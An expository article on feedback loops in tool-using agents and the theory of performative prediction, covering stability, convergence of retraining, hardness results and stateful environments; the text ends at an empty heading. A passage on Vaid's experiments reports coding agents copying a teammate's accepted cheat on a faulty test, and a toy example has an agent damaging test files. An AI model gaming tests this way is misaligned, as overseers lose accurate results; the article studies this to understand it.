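# Feedback loops in tool-using agents and the theory of performative prediction

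## Agents whose actions change what they see next

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, reading the result of each call before taking the next step. Much of what it reads is its own earlier work, such as a file it edited, a note it stored after a previous task, or a page it posted to a website. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Since 2020, a branch of learning theory called performative prediction has studied a similar loop, in which deploying a predictive model changes the data it later receives. Its theorems cover when such a loop stabilizes and how well the model performs once it does. Researchers developed the theory mostly with credit scoring and road traffic in mind, and how much of it applies to agents is far from settled.

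A coding agent's actions can change what it sees later. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one such agent, lists the likely steps for fixing a failing test: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Suppose the agent rewrites a function that parses dates, sees the tests pass, and stores a note that dates in this project put the day first. Twenty steps later, it opens the same file to fix something else and reads its own code. The test result stays in the conversation and influences what it tries next. The note loads at the start of a new session, which may be about an unrelated bug. If the note is wrong (say, only one of the project's two data feeds puts the day first), the agent may write new code that fits the note, and that code will later look like evidence that the note was right.

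Each step in the example is a tool call. The model writes a request, such as a command to run, and the software around the model executes it and adds the result as text to the context window, the text the model can read at one time. In Claude Code, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command outputs and standing instructions. When it fills up, the software replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. External memory is whatever the agent keeps outside the window and can load again. Claude Code keeps its notes in a file and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, into every new session, which otherwise starts without the earlier conversation. In retraining, developers use new data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and release the result as a new version.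 A typical agent's weights do not change between releases.

### The agent as a closed loop

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a run down as a growing history. At step t the history is

hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where q is the user's request, each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back. The model draws its next action from a distribution π(aₜ | hₜ), the environment returns oₜ, and both join the history. Lv and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the environment misbehaves, for example when a tool has a new name or returns an empty reply. Their answer is that the damage cascades: one odd observation stays in the history and conditions every later decision. The reasoning does not depend on where the oddity came from. It applies just as well when the agent's own edit caused it, although that is a step beyond what they tested.

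Software called the harness turns the agent's history into the text the model receives, executes the model's tool calls and selects what to keep. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the agent's state as the full context plus any persistent memory, and point out that the model receives only the part the harness passes on. The model alone is open-loop because it retains nothing from one step to the next, and the harness closes the loop. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, under one harness and 55.4% under another. Harnesses differ in many ways, so feedback alone may not explain the gap, but the gap shows how much an agent's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

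Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller and the model as the thing it governs. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats the model as the controller and the surrounding software as the "plant", the control engineer's word for the process under control. Both descriptions fit the same loop. The choice matters because performative prediction starts by separating a deployed model from a world that responds to it, and anyone applying it to agents has to decide which parts of the system count as the model and which as the world.

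### Four routes from output to input

The fastest way an agent's actions change what it sees later is through the context window, within a single run, as in the histories Lv and colleagues describe. An agent that writes a faulty function at step 10 may be building on it at step 30.

Feedback can also pass more slowly through memory, from one task to the next. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into operations: the system forms candidate notes from what happened, merges them into the existing store (resolving conflicts and discarding what looks useless), and later retrieves some of them for a new decision. An agent's output can therefore change considerably before the agent sees it again. In some products, a separate process rewrites the notes. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one, called dreaming, which runs on a schedule,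 reviews past sessions and reorganises the stored memories, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes. Since it pools lessons across several agents, one agent's mistaken note could in principle end up in another's memory.

Feedback through retraining is slower still. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports OpenAI's investigation into why its models so often used goblins and gremlins as metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded creature words. It explained that the habit could then reinforce itself, because the rewarded model used these words more often and some of its outputs became examples for the next round of training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins. OpenAI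 did not separate the effect of the original reward from the effect of reusing outputs, so the size of the feedback is unknown. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause.

The last way an agent's actions can change what it sees next is through other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of coding agents a problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass, along with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Every agent ran on a released model with fixed weights, so only what the agents read had changed. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. When shown an accepted cheat,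 it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The experiments mainly measure how a behaviour spreads from one agent to others. The loop closes for an individual agent when, in a later round, it reads work that its own submission has influenced.

The table lists these routes alongside the two basic objects of performative prediction: θ, the deployed model, and D, the rule for how the world's data respond to it. The next part defines both properly.

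| Route | What changes (counterpart of θ) | What responds (counterpart of D) | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context within a run | Text in the context window | Files, test results and pages that the agent reads next | Every step: seconds or minutes |
| Memory across tasks | Stored notes | Code, documents and session logs behind later notes | Every session or on a schedule: hours or days |
| Retraining | Weights | Training data that include the model's own outputs | Every model version: weeks or months |
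| Other agents | Work that the agent shares | What the other agents write afterwards | Every exchange: often minutes |

Only the retraining row is close to what the theory's founders wrote about. The other pairings are inferences that others might reasonably make differently. The speeds are also rough, but there is good reason to distinguish them. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) study AI agents that control physical systems. They give memory, parameters, tool outputs and messages their own variables, and assign separate delays to tool results and to parameter updates. They mainly argue that mechanisms that are stable on their own can destabilize each other when they run together. However, they treat messages from other agents as coming from outside the system, so their equations don't include the feedback loop through other agents.

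### Performative prediction

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of a navigation app used by a crowd leaving a concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, and the app predicts that a small country road will be quicker. So many drivers believe the prediction that the country road jams. The prediction is now false, although it was sound for the traffic before anyone read it.

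In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from commercial services. They raised the share of drivers who follow the advice from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. In heavy traffic, cars used between 4% and 14% fewer distinct stretches of road when every driver followed the advice than when none did. Carbon dioxide emissions fell at low adoption, but in Rome, for four of the six services, they rose above their starting level once adoption was high enough. These simulations contain only half of a feedback loop, because the researchers requested routes for typical traffic and the advice never reacted to the jams it caused. Performative prediction adds the other half, in which someone refits the model to the traffic it has produced.

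In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can account for its own effect and still come true, provided that outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in a survey whose main title, *Performative Prediction*, is also the title of the field's founding paper. That paper, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, first appeared in 2020 and brought the idea into machine learning.

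Its central device is the distribution map. Write θ for the model's parameters, a list of numbers. Then D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people deploy the model θ. For the navigation app, θ would be the numbers inside its travel-time model, and D(θ) the pattern of trips and travel times that results when drivers act on its predictions. The map is usually unknown to whoever deploys the model. It is also, by assumption, fixed and without memory, so that deploying the same model twice yields the same distribution both times. (A coding agent breaks that assumption as soon as it saves a file, which is why later work on environments with state matters for agents.)

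The other ingredient is a loss, ℓ(z; θ), a number that measures how badly the model θ does on a data point z. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of the model θ on the data that some model φ brings about. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data that θ itself brings about:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ brings about:

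Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.

It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it would itself bring about:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

The definitions of stability and optimality differ by a single prime mark, but testing for them requires quite different knowledge. Anyone who has deployed θ can test whether it is stable by collecting the resulting data, fitting the best model to them, and checking whether that model beats θ on those data. Repeating this procedure, deploying the new model each time, is called repeated risk minimization and is the theory's idealised version of retraining. A stable model is one that it leaves unchanged. Testing for optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an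 echo chamber, since the data it produces never contradict the model, even if a better model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example. A biased coin has a visible feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the true chance in the predicted direction. With squared error as the loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

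When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, fitting the model to a coin that no prediction has yet influenced gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model and refitting gives 0.24, then 0.248, and the sequence converges to the stable value, 0.25. At that value, the model predicts a 75% chance of heads when X is +1, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal value is one third, where the model predicts 83% but heads comes up only about 77% of the time. Its average loss is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because overstating the bias makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

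A model can score well by fitting the data as they are or by pushing the data towards something easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Whether a system discovers steering depends on how people train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) approached the same phenomenon from AI safety at about the time of the founding paper. It used a toy prediction problem in which a wrong answer now makes the next round easier. Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts the model a little after each error, did not lead the model to exploit this. When an outer loop replaced the worse-performing learners with copies of the better ones, the learners could exploit it, even though the measure of performance had not changed.

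### Unsafe regions

Krueger and colleagues also argue that a system that shifts its own data has not necessarily done anything wrong. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake. The definitions of risk, stability and optimality do not distinguish this alarm from a news feed that makes its readers more extreme and therefore more predictable, so people have to make that distinction.

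An unsafe region is a set of states or behaviours that people decide in advance a system must avoid. Control engineers have long worked with such sets. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies their method to language models by treating harmful responses as the failure set and examining which starting states could lead to it. For tool-using agents, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* builds the specification from a few yes-or-no facts that engineers select. For the coding agent at the start, these might be whether a test file still matches the version the team approved, or whether a password has appeared in a public file. A region can also be defined by behaviour over many runs, such as tampering with tests in more than one run in a thousand.

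Fixing the unsafe region beforehand and outside the loop matters. In Vaid's teams, an automated check marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. If "unsafe" had meant "rejected by the check", the cheats that spread most readily would have counted as safe.

We can now ask when we can use the results of performative prediction to show that a loop will enter its unsafe region, or that it will stay out. Stability alone is not enough to show either, because its definition involves the loss but not the region.

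Applying the theorems to an agent also requires a numerical parameter and a loss, and an agent with fixed weights may have neither in the required sense. If θ stands for the weights, it stays constant during a run, so D(θ) is a single distribution and there is no feedback to analyse. Yet Vaid's agents changed their behaviour drastically with fixed weights. One could let θ stand for the agent's stored notes instead, but the theorems need a distance between values of θ, and text has no obvious one. For example, deleting the word "not" from a note is a tiny edit with a large effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a variant of the theory that helps somewhat. In it, the data depend on a model's outputs rather than its exact parameters, so two models with the same outputs lead to the same data. This suggests comparing an agent's notes by the actions they lead to.

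The missing loss is harder to replace. When an agent writes a note or a harness compresses a conversation, there may be no procedure that searches for the text with the lowest average loss on the resulting data. Without that search, "retraining returns the same model" has no exact counterpart. Retraining a model's weights supplies both a numerical parameter and a loss, and the theory has its sharpest results for this case.

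## When repeated retraining settles down

A model that developers retrain on data it has influenced can settle down, oscillate or diverge. The outcome depends on how much the data change when the model changes, and how much the best-fitting model changes when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the product of these two sensitivities is below 1, repeated risk minimization converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting point.

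### A loop with one parameter

In the simplest case, the model is one number, θ, which is its guess at some outcome. Suppose that the outcome is exactly a + bθ whenever someone deploys θ. With squared error as the loss, the best guess for the resulting data is the outcome itself, so retraining gives

θ(next) = a + bθ.

Here a is the outcome that follows a guess of zero, and b is the strength of the feedback. A stable guess equals the outcome it produces, so θ = a + bθ, which gives θ = a/(1 − b). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that guess by b. The table shows what happens when a = 1 and the first guess is 0.

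| b | Successive guesses | Stable guess | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 | Converges, halving the error each round |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0.5 | Alternates forever |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | None | Grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, … | −5 | Grows faster and faster |

When b = −1, a stable guess exists, but retraining jumps back and forth across it. When b = 1.2, the stable guess is −5, but retraining moves away from it. So proving that a stable model exists does not prove that retraining will reach it.

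The biased coin described earlier follows the same rule with a = b = 0.2. It converged quickly because each round removed four fifths of the remaining error.

When b is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an app that predicts how long a trip will take. If it predicts a slow trip, fewer people take the route and the trip becomes faster. Suppose rain would add 12 minutes if nobody saw the forecast, and each extra minute in the forecast takes 0.2 minutes off the trip. Then θ(next) = 12 − 0.2θ, where θ is the predicted delay. A first guess of 5 minutes leads to 11, 9.8, 10.04 and 9.992. The predictions alternate above and below 10, getting closer each time, and settle there.

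### The three assumptions

Most models have many parameters, and the data they bring about form a distribution rather than a single number. The general theorem therefore replaces b with three quantities.

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between parameter vectors. W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, W₁ is the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to reshape one heap into the other. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust some of their features, such as the number of credit lines they have open, to look less risky. Each applicant shifts these features by ε times the model's weights. If the weights change by one unit, no applicant moves by more than ε, so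 the distribution moves by at most ε too. In the loop with one parameter, ε is the size of b.

The gradient of the loss describes how the loss changes as the parameters change. Smoothness means that moving a data point by one unit changes this gradient by at most β. Perdomo and colleagues set the same limit for changes in the parameters, but the argument below only needs it for changes in the data.

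Strong convexity, γ, means that the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola of curvature γ:

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The training loss is shaped like a bowl, with the best-fitting model at its lowest point. New data tilt the bowl a little, which barely moves the lowest point if the bowl is steep but can move it a long way if the bowl is shallow.

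For the squared error (y − θ)², both β and γ equal 2. They cancel, so the feedback strength ρ = εβ/γ is again the size of b.

### Why retraining shrinks distances

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces after θ is deployed. For any two models θ and θ′, the proof puts an upper bound on the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′).

1. By sensitivity, the data from the two deployments differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
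2. Now take the single model G(θ′) and compute its average gradient on both sets of data. By smoothness, the two results differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
3. G(θ′) is the best model for the data that θ′ brings about, so its average gradient on those data is zero. On the data that θ brings about, its average gradient can therefore be no larger than εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
4. G(θ) is the best model for the data that θ brings about. By strong convexity, the average gradient on those data grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from G(θ). At G(θ′), it is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.

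The last two steps put an upper and a lower limit on the same gradient, so

γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖,

and dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

Step 3 assumes that the best model does not lie on the edge of the permitted range, where the gradient might not be zero. The full proof uses an inequality that also holds on the edge.

If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Each change to the model is at most ρ times as large as the change before it, so the sequence approaches a limit. Retraining leaves that limit unchanged, which makes it performatively stable. There cannot be a second stable model, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the original distance. Cutting that distance to a thousandth of its original value takes at most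 10 rounds when ρ = 0.5, 66 when ρ = 0.9 and 688 when ρ = 0.99.

### What happens without the assumptions

A loop with ρ above 1 has lost its guarantee, but it may still converge, because ε, β and γ describe the worst case over all models and data points. The simulation of loan applicants shows how cautious the condition can be. It used 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, and applicants could change three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a version that takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting completely. None of the sensitivities they tried met the theorem's condition for that version, yet it still converged at the lower ones. (They wrote the rule by which applicants respond, so the simulation tests the mathematics and says little about real borrowers.)

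They also showed that the theorem fails if any one of its assumptions is missing. Without strong convexity, even the weakest feedback can keep retraining from settling. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best model is always at one end of the range, −1 if y is positive and 1 if y is negative. A model that starts at 0.001 jumps to −1 and then alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is.

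The example without smoothness uses a loss with a kink, where the gradient changes abruptly. Retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), even though the loss is strongly convex. When the loss is both smooth and strongly convex but ρ is 1 or more, retraining can still fail to settle, as the table shows for the one-parameter loop with b = 1 and b = 1.2.

If a small change in the model can make the data jump, no finite ε exists, and there may be no stable model. Suppose that the model's guess θ lies between 0 and 1, and that the outcome is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. With squared error, retraining replaces any guess below ½ with 1 and any other guess with 0, so the guesses alternate forever and none is stable. The performatively optimal guess is ½, but it produces only zeros, so retraining would replace it with 0. Perdomo and colleagues proved that any finite ε, however large, guarantees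 at least one stable model, provided that the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters have a closed and bounded range.

Adding a penalty on large parameters increases γ and can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can remove the stable points that mattered. For example, suppose we add a penalty to the runaway loop with b = 1.2, so that the loss becomes (y − θ)² + θ². The best guess is then half the outcome, so θ(next) = 0.5 + 0.6θ. The loop now settles, but at a prediction of 1.25 when the actual outcome is 2.5.

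Changing the units of the parameters does not help either. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that doubling the scale of θ halves ε but also changes β and γ, so ρ stays the same.

### When to deploy, and which data to keep

Repeated risk minimization assumes that a developer can fit the best model exactly, using unlimited data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied the more realistic method of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each data point. Whether the developer releases each adjusted model or keeps it private makes no difference in ordinary learning, but it matters in performative prediction because only released models change the data.

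The developer can release the model after every adjustment (greedy deployment) or make many adjustments using data from one release before the next release (lazy deployment). Both methods converge under the earlier assumptions if ρ is below 1. With greedy deployment, the error after k releases is roughly proportional to 1/k, as it would be without feedback.

Lazy deployment can achieve an error proportional to 1/kᵖ after k releases, for any power p, if the developer collects about k to the power 1.1p data points between releases. With p = 2, the hundredth release would require about 25,000 data points, ignoring constant factors. In the experiments, greedy deployment generally did better than lazy deployment when feedback was weak, and worse when it was stronger. A company that releases a retrained language model every few months is using lazy deployment.

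Both methods learn only from the most recent release. A developer could instead fit each new model to all the data so far. In the loop with b = −1, the first two guesses are then 0 and 1, which produce the outcomes 1 and 0. The third guess is their average, 0.5, and later guesses stay there. With b = 1.2, the guesses run 0, 1, 1.6, 2.04, 2.39 and keep growing, though much more slowly than before. Old data can cancel out overshooting because past outcomes lie on both sides of the stable guess, but it only slows the growth when a prediction reinforces itself.

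The theorem also has a version for neural networks, whose loss is usually not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, use the variant mentioned earlier, in which the data depend on a model's outputs, and measure how far the data move when the predictions change. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, which squared error is, however complicated the network that makes them. Retraining converges if

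√(Cε)·M/γ < 1,

where M is the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions. C limits how much rarer any input can become after a deployment than it was in the original population. If the set of prediction functions the network can represent is not convex, retraining only reaches the neighbourhood of a stable model.

In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data move. Their ε refers to the χ² divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same data point. It is finite only if the same data points are possible under both distributions. The loop with one parameter fails this test because each new guess produces a single outcome that was impossible before. The measure is better suited to a website that automatically rejects some posts, after which some of their authors change a few details and try again. Mofakhami and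 colleagues modelled such a process and found that neural networks could learn stable classifiers in it.

### Just above the threshold

In the loop with b = −1, retraining never reaches the stable guess, although simple algebra gives it. Anagnostides and colleagues found that when retraining fails at ρ = 1, a better method can always find a stable model, but the problem becomes very hard when ρ is just above 1.

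At ρ = 1, retraining never moves a model farther from a stable one. A stable model must therefore be at least as close to G(θ) as to θ, which rules out every model closer to θ. When b = −1, for example, retraining turns 0 into 1, so the stable guess must be at least 0.5. It also turns 1 into 0, so the stable guess must be at most 0.5, and these two trials together show that it is exactly 0.5. With many parameters, the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm, narrows the search space in a similar way. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of parameters and with log(1/τ), where τ is the error the developer will accept. Anagnostides and colleagues extended this result to values of ρ up to 1 plus a constant times τ⁴.

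At slightly higher values, the problem becomes PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions certainly exist but may be hard to find. In a typical one, the solver is given a description of an enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge, and the start of one path. Since the network is finite and the path cannot return to its start, it must end somewhere, and the task is to find an endpoint. Following the path always works, but it may take exponentially many steps.

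A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. That class includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. No fast method for finding Nash equilibria is known, and Anagnostides and colleagues think it unlikely that one exists.

Finding a stable model to within an error of τ is PPAD-hard even if ρ is at most about 1 + 68τ, or about 1.07 for an error of 0.001. This holds even when the loss is squared error, the data depend linearly on the parameters, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. A second result is that a method that learns about the loop only by retraining needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

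These results concern the worst case. A particular loop with ρ = 1.07 may be easy to stabilize, but a fast method that works for all such loops probably does not exist.

### Choosing among models at random

The hardness results apply to single models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around them by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Each person then encounters one model, drawn at random, and responds to that model's prediction. A mixture μ, meaning a set of models with a probability for each, is stable if no single model does better on the data that the mixture brings about:

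average over θ from μ of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average over θ from μ of Risk(θ′, D(θ)), for every θ′.

The threshold example has no stable model, but some mixtures of models are nearly stable. Suppose the developer deploys 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The first guess causes a 1 and the second a 0, so the data are half ones and half zeros. The average loss is about 0.255, while the best single guess for those data, 0.5, would have a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.005. Moving 0.49 closer to 0.5 makes this gap arbitrarily small.

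Not every mixture is stable. In this example, ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1. An equal mixture of those two guesses has an average loss of 1 because each is always wrong, while a constant guess of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

Farina and Perdomo showed how to find a stable mixture using online learning, a branch of learning theory in which a learner chooses a model in each round and then sees some data. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is the loss it incurred minus the loss of the best single model in hindsight:

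Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

A no-regret algorithm makes this total grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Researchers designed such algorithms to work even when an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. Data that change in response to each deployed model are a special case of this setting, and usually a much milder one. The regret guarantee therefore holds without any assumption about the distribution map.

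It remains to get from regret, which concerns individual data points, to stability, which concerns distributions. Compare the deployed models with any rival θ′.

1. In each round, the deployed model's expected disadvantage against θ′ on D(θₜ) equals its disadvantage on the observed point zₜ, plus a sampling error.
2. Over all rounds, the observed disadvantages add up to no more than the regret.
3. The sampling errors average out to zero, because the algorithm has already settled on θₜ when zₜ arrives as a random draw from D(θₜ).

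An equal mixture of θ₁, …, θ_T is therefore stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the random data. The proof assumes a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm, but not that the data respond smoothly or weakly to the deployed model.

For strongly convex losses, fitting each model to all past data is a no-regret algorithm. In the threshold example, this method starts from a guess of 1 and produces 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. Farina and Perdomo's general bound for this method guarantees that the mixture is stable to within about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, ordinary gradient descent also works, but the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

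They suggest that this explains why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback, but the theorem supports a narrower conclusion. If the loop with b = 1.2 can only guess between 0 and 10, retraining raises the guess to 10 and keeps it there. The outcome is then 13, and no permitted guess is closer to it, so the loop counts as stable even though the guess has risen as far as the limit allows.

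### How many deployments it takes

Releasing a model is often more expensive than collecting data. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of releases, reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 releases. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced the number to about d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the acceptable error. For 10 parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

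After each release, the algorithm estimates the average gradient on the resulting data. The gradient shows which side of the deployed model could contain a better one. The algorithm discards the other side and deploys a model from inside the remaining region. Once that region is small enough, no single alternative can outperform every deployed model by more than a small margin. The algorithm then calculates, without further releases, probabilities for the deployed models such that no alternative outperforms the mixture by more than τ.

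Farina and Perdomo also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when τ is below roughly 1/d. But for a language model with billions of weights, d log(1/τ) is in the billions, so this method is practical only for models with few parameters.

If ρ is at most 1, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters of the mixture's models. The single model is stable to within the same error, provided the mixture meets a slightly stronger form of stability, which the algorithm's mixtures can also satisfy. The number of releases does not grow as ρ approaches 1, whereas repeated risk minimization keeps getting slower.

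Randomization cannot make up for a loss that is not convex. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the data point z always equals the deployed θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (θ − z)². The loss falls as θ gets farther from z, but the two are equal for every deployed model, so its loss is always 1. On the data from any mixture, at least one of θ = 0 and θ = 1 would have an average loss of at most 0.75, so no mixture is stable to within less than 0.25.

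### Which assumptions an agent breaks

Perdomo and colleagues noted that their framework also covers systems that act. For such systems, θ describes a policy, and D(θ) is the distribution of states and actions that the policy produces. Retraining means collecting a batch of runs with the current policy and finding the best policy for that batch. A tool-using agent whose developers retrain it on its own runs fits this description. None of these authors tested whether such agents satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so any claim about whether they do is inference.

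The first difficulty is that an agent's actions are discrete. It either edits the test file or doesn't. If the software always picks the most probable command, a tiny change in the weights can switch which command the agent runs. The data then change abruptly, so no finite ε exists. If the agent instead samples its commands at random, their probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so ε may be finite. It could still be large, because small differences add up over a long run. If a change in the weights gives each step an independent 1% chance of turning out differently, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of differing somewhere.

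Thresholds are common in the software around agents. A typical project accepts a code change only if every test passes, and the automated check in Vaid's experiments worked similarly. Farina and Perdomo argue that thresholds are also common wherever people act on predictions. They cite data from public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff for receiving extra help. An agent that works on many tasks, with some randomness in each, may still produce data that change smoothly overall, because the jumps occur at different places. An agent that repeats one task near its threshold gets no such smoothing, and retraining may have no stable model to converge to.

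The loss is the most serious obstacle. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so neither γ nor ρ exists. Mofakhami and colleagues avoid this problem by working with predictions instead of weights, but their theorem needs a limit on the gradient of the loss. Language models usually train on the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct next word, and the gradient of that loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A developer would have to keep the probabilities above some minimum for the theorem to apply.

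The results on mixtures hold even with thresholds and strong feedback, but they depend on a no-regret algorithm, and for some non-convex losses no algorithm of the required kind exists. To get the guarantee, a developer would also have to keep old versions of the agent in service and assign one at random to each task, whereas a new version normally replaces the old one.

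## Theory for environments with state and sequences of actions

The distribution map D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, but an agent's environment also depends on what the agent did earlier. If a coding agent deletes a test file, an agent with the same weights will face a different project the next day. An agent's actions also affect which choices it has later. After sending a customer the wrong invoice, it can send a correction, but it can no longer choose not to send the invoice. Stateful performative prediction extends the theory by letting the next data depend on the present data, and performative reinforcement learning adds sequences of decisions.

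### A world that remembers

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace D(θ) with a transition map, Tr. If d is the present distribution of data and a developer deploys θ, the next distribution is

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

In one of their examples, loan applicants hear about a bank's new model at different speeds, so some still respond to an older one. For a coding agent, d could give the probability of each possible project state, and Tr would describe how one more task changes those probabilities.

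Once the world has a state, the data can keep changing for months while θ stays fixed. We can therefore ask whether the world settles if the model stays the same, and whether the model and the world settle together if developers keep retraining. Only the first question applies to an agent with fixed weights.

Brown and colleagues answer both questions under a condition they call joint sensitivity:

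W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The term with W₁(d, d′) limits how much of a difference in the present state survives into the next one. The term with ‖θ − θ′‖ limits the effect of changing the model, so it is zero if the model stays fixed. If ε is also below 1, each round brings any two distributions closer together, and the world converges to a single long-run distribution that depends on the model but not on the initial distribution.

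Suppose that in each task an agent damages an intact test file with probability 0.02, and that reviewers repair a damaged file with probability 0.18. If x is the probability that the file is damaged, then

x(next) = 0.02 + 0.8x.

x approaches 0.1 whatever state the file starts in, and each task reduces the difference between x and 0.1 by a fifth. If each task instead reversed the previous task's change, the file would alternate between two versions forever, even though the model never changed.

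If nobody repairs the file, x(next) = 0.02 + 0.98x. The world still settles, but on a damaged file. The probability of damage passes one half after 35 tasks and approaches 1. If two different outcomes are irreversible, there may be no single long-run distribution. For example, a project that has published its code under one licence may never move to another, so its long-run state depends on where it started. In such a case ε is at least 1.

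### Retraining while the world catches up

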